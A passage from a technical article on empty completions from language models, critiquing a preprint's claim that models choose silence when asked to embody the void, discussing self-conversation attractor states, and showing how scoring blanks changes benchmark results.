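Outside tests also can't show why a model gave the end-of-turn token a high probability. An unusual token, a pattern in the conversation, safety training or the meaning of the prompt could each be the cause. A researcher can change the prompt to learn which features lead to blanks, but in a closed model can't see how those features raise the token's probability.

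The provider's own label doesn't fully solve these problems, because the software that produces it can be wrong. Google's API once left out `MAX_TOKENS`, LiteLLM reports a malformed tool call as `stop`, and Anthropic's Managed Agents service can mark a refused turn as `end_turn`. Counts can also be wrong, as OpenAI's totals for GPT-5.6 were.

A researcher can check a label by testing what should follow from it. If `length` is correct, empty completions should become rarer as the token cap rises. If `content_filter` is correct, they should depend on the content of the prompt or answer and not on the cap. Response times also help, since the researcher measures them independently. `stop` is the hardest label to check because it fits so many causes. When it is the only evidence, a researcher should record that the API reported a normal ending, without concluding that the model itself ended the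 output.

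## Do models choose silence because of what a prompt means?

The 2026 preprint *Cross-Model Semantic Void Convergence Under Embodiment Prompting* says that models do choose silence because of what a prompt means. It reports that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 return empty completions when told to embody a concept of nothingness, such as the void, but answer normally when told to embody something else. The code is in the GitHub account of Rayan Pal, who reported similar empty completions from GPT-5.1 in December 2025.

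If the preprint is right, a prompt's meaning can cause a model to return an empty completion, and the same meanings do this in models from two companies. But the output caps in Pal's other tests were small enough to explain most of their empty completions. Long conversations between copies of Claude provide better evidence that models drift towards silence, although most of the replies counted as silence contain visible text.

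### The void prompts

The preprint's system prompt begins "You are the concept the user names. Embody it completely." It then tells the model to output only what the concept would say or express. The user's message is "Be the void." Control prompts name other concepts, such as thunder.

Pal ran the main prompts 30 times each at temperature 0 and got the same result every time. Among the controls, GPT-5.2 returned one blank in 30 calls for thunder, which Pal attributes to small rounding differences on the servers. At temperature 0, a model could return 30 blanks in a row whether its tendency to return a blank is strong or very slight.

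The abstract claims "token-budget independence", meaning that the blanks don't depend on the output cap. Much of the preprint's argument rests on this claim, but the abstract gives no caps, finish reasons or reasoning token counts to support it. The claim would be convincing if the same blanks appeared with a cap of several thousand tokens, a normal finish reason and almost no output tokens.

One reader tried "Be the void." through OpenRouter with the same system prompt. Without a token cap, the model used 153 reasoning tokens and answered "∅", the symbol for the empty set. With a cap of 100, it used all 100 tokens on reasoning and returned a blank, which is unsurprising given that the uncapped call used 153 for reasoning.

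This replication shows that a cap can produce this blank, but not that a cap produced Pal's. The reader reported only one result at each setting and did not name the model. That model was also reasoning, while the models in Pal's tests may not have been. If GPT-5.2, like the GPT-6 models, accepted a temperature setting only with reasoning off, Pal's calls to it involved no reasoning.

### What could explain the GPT-5.2 blanks?

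A token cap could still be responsible even if reasoning was off. In the GPT-5.4 reports described earlier, a 100-token cap with reasoning off produced a blank in Chat Completions but not in the Responses API. In a February 2026 post, Pal (rayanpal_) similarly says that GPT behaves differently when the caller reaches the "same weights" through a different API. Pal treats this as a difference in alignment, but the GPT-5.4 reports suggest a simpler reason, which is that Chat Completions handles capped answers differently.

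A cap also explains the single blank for thunder slightly better than an immediate ending does. If the output varies in length and the cap is close to its usual length, an occasional control will come back blank. A rounding difference could cause an immediate ending only if the end-of-turn token were almost as probable as the first word of thunder's answer. That could happen under a system prompt that allows silence this freely, but thunder would then be a poor control. One blank is very little evidence either way, and a server fault could also have caused it.

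Ordinary instruction following can explain why the void produces blanks when most other concepts don't. The system prompt asks for only what the concept would express, and a void would express nothing, so either an empty answer or "∅" is a reasonable way to follow the instruction.

The preprint says it separates the effect of embodiment from ordinary instruction following. But its abstract reports that more concepts produce blanks when the prompt explicitly permits silence, as one would expect from a model that follows instructions. The abstract's "partial adversarial resistance" presumably means that some attempts to make the model speak failed. Models usually give an operator's system prompt priority over a user's message, so this could also be instruction following.

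Another reader suggested that training with tools might make blank answers more natural. A model that often works with programs has to learn that some print nothing, and predicting what the void would say resembles predicting the output of an empty program. Nobody in the discussion tested this.

An immediate end of turn explains how a model produces a blank but not why, so the model could still be following instructions. GPT-5.2 might obey the prompt by generating its end-of-turn token first. Without the finish reason and token counts, whether to attribute the blank to a token cap or an immediate ending depends on whether the claim that blanks occur regardless of token budget is correct.

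### Claude may be silent for a different reason

For Claude Opus 4.6, hitting the token cap is a less likely explanation for an empty completion unless thinking was on or the cap was only a few tokens. Claude is known to end its turn with no content in other situations, such as when a caller sends back a finished answer. A system prompt that makes silence the correct response could raise the probability of the end-of-turn token in the same way.

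The stop reason would largely answer this question, but nobody has published it. For now, the most plausible explanation is that Claude follows the instruction by ending its turn.

The agreement between GPT-5.2 and Claude is therefore less striking than the preprint suggests. Both models may have followed the same unusual instruction, or one may have followed it while the other reached its token limit.

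Current models do not go silent just because a prompt discusses emptiness. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) gave eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a 171-word system prompt based on four contemplative principles, including emptiness. The models still answered two long questionnaires about their beliefs. On average, the prompt made them rate the world as safer and more alive. It did not tell them to output only what emptiness would express, as Pal's prompt did, and that instruction may explain the difference.

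### Caps of one, two and 100 tokens

The February post reports tests at temperature 0 with no system prompt, so an instruction to embody a concept can't explain the empty responses. It defines a "void" as an empty string that the API returns "despite using tokens". A response that uses its entire token limit on reasoning also fits this definition.

| Model | Output cap | Blank | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
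| GPT-5.2 | 100 | All 18 tokens from Semitic languages | Factual controls |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | All 18 characters for basic concepts | None of the 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 5 of the 18 | 13 of the 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | Everything, including "Hello" | Nothing |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2 | Nothing | Everything |

The Gemini results are the easiest to explain. Gemini 2.0 Flash doesn't reason first, so it can use both tokens for text, whereas Gemini 3 Flash could use up its two tokens on thinking. Gemini 3 Flash returned a blank even for "Hello", which has no special connection with nothingness, so this test can't detect an effect of meaning in that model. The blank also contradicts the post's conclusion that models "choose silence over fabrication", because there is nothing to fabricate in reply to a greeting.

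The factual controls for GPT-5.2 look more impressive, but they differ from the test prompts in more than meaning. A simple factual question may need little or no reasoning, while a model given a single foreign word with no instruction might well use 100 tokens working out what the user wants. A fairer control would be 18 ordinary words from the same languages, such as "table" and "shoe", sent in the same format. The researcher could raise the cap for both groups and compare their reasoning token counts.

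With a cap of one token, Claude can return only the first token of an answer, which may contain no visible text. The stop reason would again show whether Claude had ended its answer or the cap had cut it off.

The five characters that still produced blanks from Opus 4.6 also fit the theory badly. They are 空 (emptiness), 有 (existence), 善 (good), 一 (one) and ⊥ (a logical symbol for contradiction). The post calls them "foundations", a category broad enough to include both emptiness, which is close to the void, and existence, which is nearly its opposite. If Opus 4.6 starts its replies to these characters with a different kind of token, that would explain the pattern without reference to meaning.

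In another test, GPT used tokens but returned no text when asked to predict Claude's output. The post calls this a "reasoning void". Predicting another model's exact words is likely to lead to long reasoning, so the 100-token cap is again probably the cause. The results are also digitally signed, which can show that nobody has altered the records since they were signed, but not why the text is missing.

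*Textual Emergence and the Void* (Pal, December 2025) used a similar task with a larger cap of 400 tokens. Pal asked GPT-5.1 to predict exactly what Claude Sonnet 4.5 would say in response to five questions about topics such as consciousness and deception. Four responses were blank, and the fifth was an 807-character explanation of why GPT-5.1 could not make the prediction.

At about four characters per token, that explanation took roughly 200 tokens, leaving at most 200 for reasoning. Somewhat longer reasoning on the other questions would be enough to leave no room for an answer. Pal instead concludes that GPT-5.1 cannot represent how Claude thinks, and points out that Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted GPT-4.1 with 80% accuracy. That difference could also arise if GPT-5.1 used its tokens on reasoning and Claude did not.

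The instructions for repeating the experiment specify a limit of exactly 400 tokens and warn that any change to the settings may affect the result. This seems inconsistent with the later claim that the limit does not matter.

Pal also reports a 2.4% probability of getting this many blanks by chance. Such a figure depends on how often blanks would normally occur, and Pal states no baseline. If each question has probability $p$ of producing a blank, the chance of at least four blanks in five is

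$$5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

The probability is 2.4% if the baseline is about 28%, but almost 19% if the baseline is 50%. Even a very small probability would show only that blanks were unusually common, which an exhausted cap would also explain.

### Claude's conversations with itself

Anthropic published a more careful record of apparent silence in its May 2025 system card, a technical report on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic had two copies of Opus 4 talk to each other with minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom", and analysed 200 of these 30-turn conversations.

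In 90% to 100% of the interactions, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence, then moved on to mutual gratitude and spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, and they commonly included Sanskrit, emoji or "silence in the form of empty space". The system card calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a process tends to move towards from many starting points.

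Much of the silence was expressed in visible text. In Anthropic's example, one copy writes a folded-hands emoji and the word "Silence" in brackets, and the other answers "Perfect stillness". Neither message is an empty completion. Messages made only of blank space would count as empty completions, but Anthropic doesn't say how many there were.

Opus 4 also reached this state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though those tests, unlike the open-ended conversations, gave it specific and sometimes harmful tasks. One conversation about hidden criminal networks ended with Claude writing about emptiness, using the Chinese characters for one, nothingness and emptiness, each with a translation or reading beside it.

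When the copies could end the conversation, they usually did after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they stopped before the spiritual language, emoji and silence. This suggests that the copies went nearly silent partly because the experiment required another message after they had finished. If so, this resembles what happens when a caller sends a completed answer back to Claude and there is nothing to add.

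### Other models end in other ways

*Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises a 2026 Anthropic experiment that ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of seven Claude models. The bliss state accounted for 32% of endings with Opus 4.1 but had disappeared in models from version 4.5 onwards.

| Model | Common ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
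| Claude Opus 4.6 | Single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Circular discussion of being unable to conclude | 55% |

In every model, few conversations ended in empty or whitespace-only exchanges. After 30 turns with very little direction, Opus 4.6 most often shrank its messages to an emoji, which is still text. This matters for the void preprint because Opus 4.6 is one of its two models.

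A February 2026 replication on the forum LessWrong, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, included GPT-5.2, the preprint's other model. A commenter there described its conversations as drifting towards engineering. Another commenter compressed each model's conversations to measure repetition, since repetitive text shrinks more. Conversations between copies of GPT-5.2 shrank by a factor of about 11, as did those of Opus 4.6, while those of Trinity Large, an open model, shrank by a factor of 57. Some open models had fallen into word-for-word repetition.

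Conversations between models often end in repetition in other experiments too. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), 35 of 50 opening sentences led a pair of models into loops within 25 turns. The models then kept copying each other's last message until the experiment ended. The bliss state is not limited to Claude either. Lopez-Sola and colleagues ran 60-message conversations with six models from six companies, and several reached it.

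### Why would a conversation shrink?

One explanation is that small tendencies grow when a model talks to itself. If Claude leans slightly towards warmth, its copy answers with a little more warmth, and the effect builds over many turns. Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, an interview with two Anthropic researchers, introduces the behaviour as "some sort of feedback loop".

Evidence from other models partly supports this account. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for up to 20 turns. They converted each message into a list of numbers representing its content and style, then compared where the conversations ended. For each model, they divided the average squared distance to the nearest other model's endpoints by the spread of the model's own endpoints. The ratio ranged from 1.5 to 4.1,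 so each model's endpoints were closer to one another, on average, than to any other model's.

The pattern also appeared when the copies had neutral roles instead of opposing sides, and when Ko and Geiping repeated selected debates with three random seeds. Each model therefore seems to have tendencies of its own that a long conversation brings out. This fits the feedback account, but Ko and Geiping did not measure silence.

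A feedback loop could shorten a conversation if it amplifies a tendency toward brevity. A short message tends to get a short reply, and after enough turns only an emoji may remain. Measuring the length of each message over time would show whether messages shorten gradually or suddenly.

A related idea is that each copy becomes easier to predict until there is nothing new to say. Researchers could test this by measuring the model's uncertainty about each next token, which should fall as the conversation continues. But falling uncertainty would not by itself explain silence, because a long string of identical symbols is also easy to predict. One of Anthropic's conversations contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

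The LessWrong post suggests that long conversations weaken the effects of a model's chat training, so that it behaves more like the base model, the version before that training. Early training versions of the open model OLMo repeated tokens much as its base model did, which supports the idea for that model. The idea explains repetitive output better than empty completions, because base models tend to continue text.

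The seven-turn result makes having no way to end the conversation the best-supported part of any explanation for Claude's near-silence. Opus 4 continued until it was nearly silent when it had to keep replying, but usually stopped earlier when it could.

### What would show a preference for silence?

An experiment would first have to rule out the cap, with reasoning off and several thousand output tokens allowed. The prompts should then separate nothingness from having nothing to say. A stone exists but doesn't speak, while the void could have lines in a play. Under Pal's system prompt, suitably adapted for the play, the two explanations predict different results:

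| Prompt | If the model follows the instruction | If nothingness itself ends the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Be the void | Blank | Blank |
| Be a stone | Blank | Text |
| Be the void in a scene where it speaks | Text | Blank |
| Be thunder | Text | Text |

Pal's main comparison resembles the first and last rows, where the predictions are the same. The two middle rows would be more informative.

To test for a preference, a researcher has to give the model a choice. Anthropic tested preferences more generally by showing Opus 4 pairs of tasks and telling it to complete whichever it preferred. Some tasks let it opt out, such as "Do nothing". Over 75 rounds of comparison, about 90% of the positive and ambiguous tasks rated above the average opt-out task, while 87.2% of harmful tasks rated below it. Opus 4 therefore showed no general preference for doing nothing, although it usually preferred opting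 out to causing harm.

A version for the void could ask the model to answer A or B to choose between writing a sentence about a concept and leaving its next message empty. The prompt should not tell the model to embody anything. Half of the trials would use the void and half would use thunder, with the two options in random order. Because the model would give its choice in visible text, a response that was lost or that used up its token cap could not be mistaken for a choice of silence.

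Suppose the model chose the empty message in 80 of 100 trials about the void and 20 of 100 about thunder. That would be good evidence that the model tends to choose silence about the void. The evidence would be stronger if the model also gave up tasks it normally rates highly, and if different wordings produced the same result.

The researcher could also give the model a command for ending the conversation. Anthropic tried this with 850 simulated users. Opus 4 most often left conversations about harmful content, privacy violations or sexual content, and rarely left those about coding or legal advice. If a model used the command more often in conversations about the void than in those about thunder, that would be clearer evidence than a blank completion, because the model has to write the command.

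Even a consistent choice might not reveal what a model likes, if it likes anything. A commenter on the LessWrong post compared the endings of these conversations to finishing a bowl of potato chips out of habit, when you are already full and each chip makes you feel worse.

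## How do empty completions change benchmark scores?

A researcher who runs a benchmark has to decide how to score empty completions, often without knowing their cause. This decision can affect scores more than any real difference between the models. In one mathematics test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores about 68% if empty completions count as wrong and about 90% if the researcher leaves them out.

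### Four ways to score a blank

Let $N$ be the number of calls, $B$ the number of blanks and $C$ the number of correct answers.

| Policy | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Count blanks as wrong: $C/N$ | How often does one request return a correct answer? | Blames the model for faults in the service or the settings |
| Drop blanks: $C/(N-B)$ | How accurate are the answers that arrive? | May leave out the hardest questions |
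| Retry blanks | How accurate is the service for someone who tries again? | Hides how often the first attempt failed |
| Report blanks separately | How accurate are the answers, and how often is there none? | Gives two numbers, so there is no single ranking |

Reporting blanks separately is usually the best choice, because readers can work out the first two scores for themselves. They can also work out limits on the score the model would have had if it had answered everything. That score is lowest if all the missing answers would have been wrong and highest if they would all have been right:

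$$\frac{C}{N} \le \text{full score} \le \frac{C+B}{N}$$

The distance between the limits is $B/N$, the blank rate, so a model with 2% blanks has a score that is uncertain by 2 percentage points. At 40% blanks, the 40-point range is too wide for the score to be very informative.

### Two Gemini models with hundreds of blanks

*WirelessMathBench-XL* has 800 test problems, so its blank counts for two preview models give these limits:

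| | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Gemini 3 Flash Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks | 196 (24.5%) | 350 (43.8%) |
| Accuracy on the rest | 89.6% | 89.3% |
| Correct answers | About 541 | About 402 |
| Score if blanks count as wrong | About 68% | About 50% |
| Score if every blank would have been correct | About 92% | About 94% |

Five other models, tested with a cap of 16,384 tokens, scored between 86.5% and 91.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro could therefore rank above all five or far below them. The Flash model has the higher upper limit only because more of its answers are missing.

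The researchers left both models out of their comparisons because they judged that the blanks came from an API fault and did not reflect the models' quality. They report accuracy on the remaining answers only to explain the exclusion.

In *The LALA Benchmark*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had no blanks among 2,367 recorded responses, compared with a blank rate of 24.5% in a different study. The difference probably has more to do with the service, the settings or the prompts than with a fixed property of the model.

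Excluding the models makes sense for a comparison of mathematical ability, but a developer choosing a model would want to know that one request in four came back empty. An appendix to the paper gives the rates.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.3% with a cap of 2,048 tokens, lower than a 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained themselves. With a cap of 16,384 tokens, it scored 86.9%. Because the researchers could change the cap, they kept Gemini 2.5 Pro and reported the higher score in their main results.

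Only 21 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 800 responses were blank under the lower cap, so blanks can explain at most 2.6 of the 45.6 points it lost. Most of the loss came from answers that contained some text. These averaged 435 characters, compared with 2,261 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, because reasoning had used most of the allowance. A low blank rate therefore doesn't prove that the cap was high enough, and researchers also need to count the answers that stop early.

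### Why dropping blanks can bias a score

Dropping blanks is safe if they strike at random. Let $b$ be the blank rate, $a$ the accuracy on the questions with answers, and $q$ the accuracy the model would have had on the others. The full score is $(1-b)a + bq$, so dropping the blanks overstates it by

$$a - \big[(1-b)a + bq\big] = b(a - q)$$

The error is zero when $q = a$. But if Gemini 3.1 Pro would have solved only 70% of its 196 missing problems, its full score would be 84.8%, which is 4.8 points lower than its score with blanks excluded and below the scores of all five models with the larger cap.

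The value of $q$ is probably lower than $a$. Hard questions lead to longer reasoning, which is more likely to reach the cap, and sensitive questions are more likely to trigger a filter. Researchers can't observe $q$ directly, but they can check how other models did on the same questions.

The scores published with *The LALA Benchmark* cover 17 models' answers to 236 questions. Experts wrote the questions, and human graders marked the answers. Of the 4,012 responses, 41 were blank, and all of them scored zero. For each of three models, the table shows the other 16 models' average score on the questions that model left blank. The average across the whole benchmark is roughly 40%.

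| Model with blanks | Blanks | Other models' average on those questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 6 | 28% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 7 | 25% |
| Ministral 3 14B Base | 22 | 53% |

Fable and GPT-OSS left harder questions blank, so dropping their blanks would probably inflate their scores slightly. Ministral Base left easier questions blank, so dropping them would probably bias its score downward. These groups of blanks are small, but they show why a researcher should check the direction of the bias rather than assume it.

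The benchmark also shows that a filter can block harmless questions. In a second run with reworded questions, Fable returned 47 blanks, all logged as content filtering. The filter blocked every version of three questions. One asked for a linguistic analysis of the nonsense sentence "precutatording aferts can be retrous". Another contained a passage from Kant with the word "genome" deliberately inserted.

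Fable also returned empty completions for these three questions in the first run. The records don't include a reason, but a filter probably caused those blanks too. The other three blanks from that run remain unexplained.

### When dropping failures reverses a ranking

The second run covered 222 of the questions, with up to ten versions of each, and GPT-5.6 Sol graded the answers. Ministral 3 14B Reasoning returned no readable answer to 757 of its 2,131 prompts, or 35.5%. Whether it ranks above or below Ministral 3 14B Instruct depends on how the researchers score these failures.

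| Scoring | Reasoning | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| All 222 questions, with failures scored as zero | 19.3% | 27.9% |
| The 199 questions for which Reasoning had an answer, with failures dropped | 29.8% | 28.3% |

The second row uses the same questions for both models, which removes one source of bias. Judging by the figures, Instruct averaged about 24% on the 23 questions left out, so these were somewhat harder than the rest. The comparison is still unequal because, within the 199 questions, Reasoning's score leaves out the versions on which it failed, while Instruct's includes every version.

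The first run casts doubt on Reasoning's lead. In that run, Reasoning returned text for every question, and the human graders gave it 29.7%, against 34.9% for Instruct on the shared questions. Reasoning also ran at temperature 1 in the first run and 0 in the second. MiniMax M2.5 got stuck in loops at temperature 0 and mostly recovered at 1, and Reasoning may have had a similar problem at 0. If so, the 19.3% mainly reflects an unsuitable temperature.

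A stricter approach keeps only the questions that every model answered. In the first run, this left 187 of the 222 shared questions. No model's score changed by more than 1.3 points, and the top eight places stayed the same, so the 41 blanks had little effect on the ranking.

However, this approach discards a lot of data. The blanks made up 1% of the responses but affected 39 of the 236 questions, or 17%. The approach can also lower the score of a model that had no blanks, since it removes that model's good answers to any question another model left blank. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 64.4% to 63.4% this way.

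### A measure that depends on the policy

*System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (Żatuchin, 2026) tests whether a program can identify which AI system wrote a recommendation. Its data include five GPT-5.2 responses to each of 250 prompts, and 136 of these 1,250 responses are blank. They are very likely the same 136 blanks that *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* could not explain.

The blanks clustered on 43 prompts, 13 of which produced a blank all five times. When GPT-5.2 did answer the affected prompts, its answers had a median length of 4,104 characters, compared with 2,654 on other prompts. Questions about health technology accounted for 64 blanks and questions about e-commerce for 3. Żatuchin attributes the blanks to GPT-5.2's behaviour under the 1,024-token output cap.

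Żatuchin tried three policies on GPT-5.2's results:

| Policy | Answers that name no brand | Brands per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the blanks | 2.0% | 3.89 |
| Drop every response to the 43 affected prompts | 1.3% | 3.95 |
| Count a blank as an answer that names no brand | 12.5% | 3.49 |

An earlier version of the analysis used the last policy. A reader could have concluded that GPT-5.2 avoids naming a brand in one in eight answers, although most of those answers were empty.

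The other results were more stable. Under all three policies, GPT-5.2 named more brands than Gemini 3 Flash, which averaged 3.01. The program also identified the system behind at least 99.97% of the responses in this part of the data. Including the blanks made this easier, because only GPT-5.2 returned them.

Even without the blanks, the comparison between the models is still unfair, because the same cap cut off 83.1% of Gemini's answers mid-sentence. An unfinished list may contain fewer brands than the complete list would have.

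### Failures hidden inside a score

Some studies score every kind of failure the same way. In *Trace as State*, Zou and Tang (2026) had each model read a long text twice, with its reasoning from the first reading placed before the text on the second. They scored a response as a failure if it was blocked, missing, unfinished or filtered.

Scoring missing answers as wrong is a sensible way to measure how often the method produces a correct answer, but a higher score can then mean that the answers improved, that more of them arrived, or both. On one task about tracing connections in a graph, DeepSeek V4 Pro's score rose from 29.2% on the first reading to 81.8% on the second. The models used their highest reasoning effort, and Zou and Tang set no output cap of their own, so an unknown default cap may have applied. If it did, and the second reading needed less reasoning, fewer responses would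 have reached the cap. Counting the missing and unfinished answers for each reading would show how much this contributed to the gain.

Kazemi, Saad and colleagues (2026) report failures in more detail in *A Multi-Layer Reference-Free Completeness Framework for Retrieval Tuning in ESG KPI Extraction*. They used an open-weight model to find figures in companies' sustainability reports, asking 29 questions about each of 300 documents. They sort unusable responses into seven categories, including technical errors, several kinds of refusal and answers of the wrong type, such as a reply with no number when the question asks for one. Answers of the wrong type made up 6% to 10% of all responses, and counting only blanks would have missed them. One category combines empty text with a written "n/a", and a study of empty completions would need to separate the two.

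A valid JSON record with blank fields also needs its own category, especially when a model acts as the grader. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, for example, models looked for errors in code comments. A program could read a blank list of errors from such a grader as "no errors found" and give the comment full marks. If the grader returns no text, the comment has no grade, and the researcher has to rerun the grader or leave the comment out.

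### What retries can hide

A program that retries empty completions may record a question as blank only if every attempt came back empty. In *The LALA Benchmark*, Fable had blanks on six of 236 questions, and its records show three attempts at each of the six. A question answered on the second or third attempt would not be counted as blank.

The blank rate on the first attempt could therefore be much higher than the recorded 2.5%. At one extreme, the same six questions always fail and the others never do, which gives a rate of 2.5%. At the other, every question has the same chance $p$ of failing on each attempt:

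$$p^3 = \frac{6}{236} \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx 0.29$$

The final count is consistent with anything between these two rates, assuming that the attempts are independent.

Retries can also change which answers enter the score. Suppose a model gets a difficult question right 80% of the time when it reasons at length and 40% of the time when it reasons briefly, but only the brief reasoning fits under the cap. A program that retries until it receives text will keep only the answers with brief reasoning. The reported score on that question will be 40%, with no blanks, and readers won't be able to tell from the results that the cap was too low.

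### What a paper should report

For each model, a paper should give the number of calls, blanks and correct answers, and state how it scored the blanks. It should also include:

- the finish reasons and token counts of the blanks, with filter blocks and failed requests listed separately
- the output cap and reasoning effort, or a note that the provider's default applied
- the number of retries, what triggered them and how many first attempts were blank
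- the questions that produced blanks and other models' scores on them
- any change in the ranking when the blanks count as wrong or are left out.

Inspect, an open-source evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, helps by recording a stop reason with each model output. But it translates the providers' different values into its own set, so researchers should also keep the raw responses, as they should with a gateway.

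It also helps to decide before the study how many blanks make a model unfit to rank. One rule could be to exclude a model from the ranking if its blank rate is larger than the score differences the benchmark is meant to detect. The five models with the larger cap in *WirelessMathBench-XL* are less than 5 points apart, so a blank rate of 5% would make a model's place among them uncertain. A paper that excludes a model should still publish that model's counts.

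A paper can report all of this in a few sentences, as in this example with invented numbers: "Of 1,000 calls, 60 returned no text. Of these, 45 reached the output cap of 8,000 tokens, 12 had a content-filter flag and 3 had no finish reason. We did not retry them. The model gave 752 correct answers, which is 75.2% of all calls and 80.0% of the calls that returned text."
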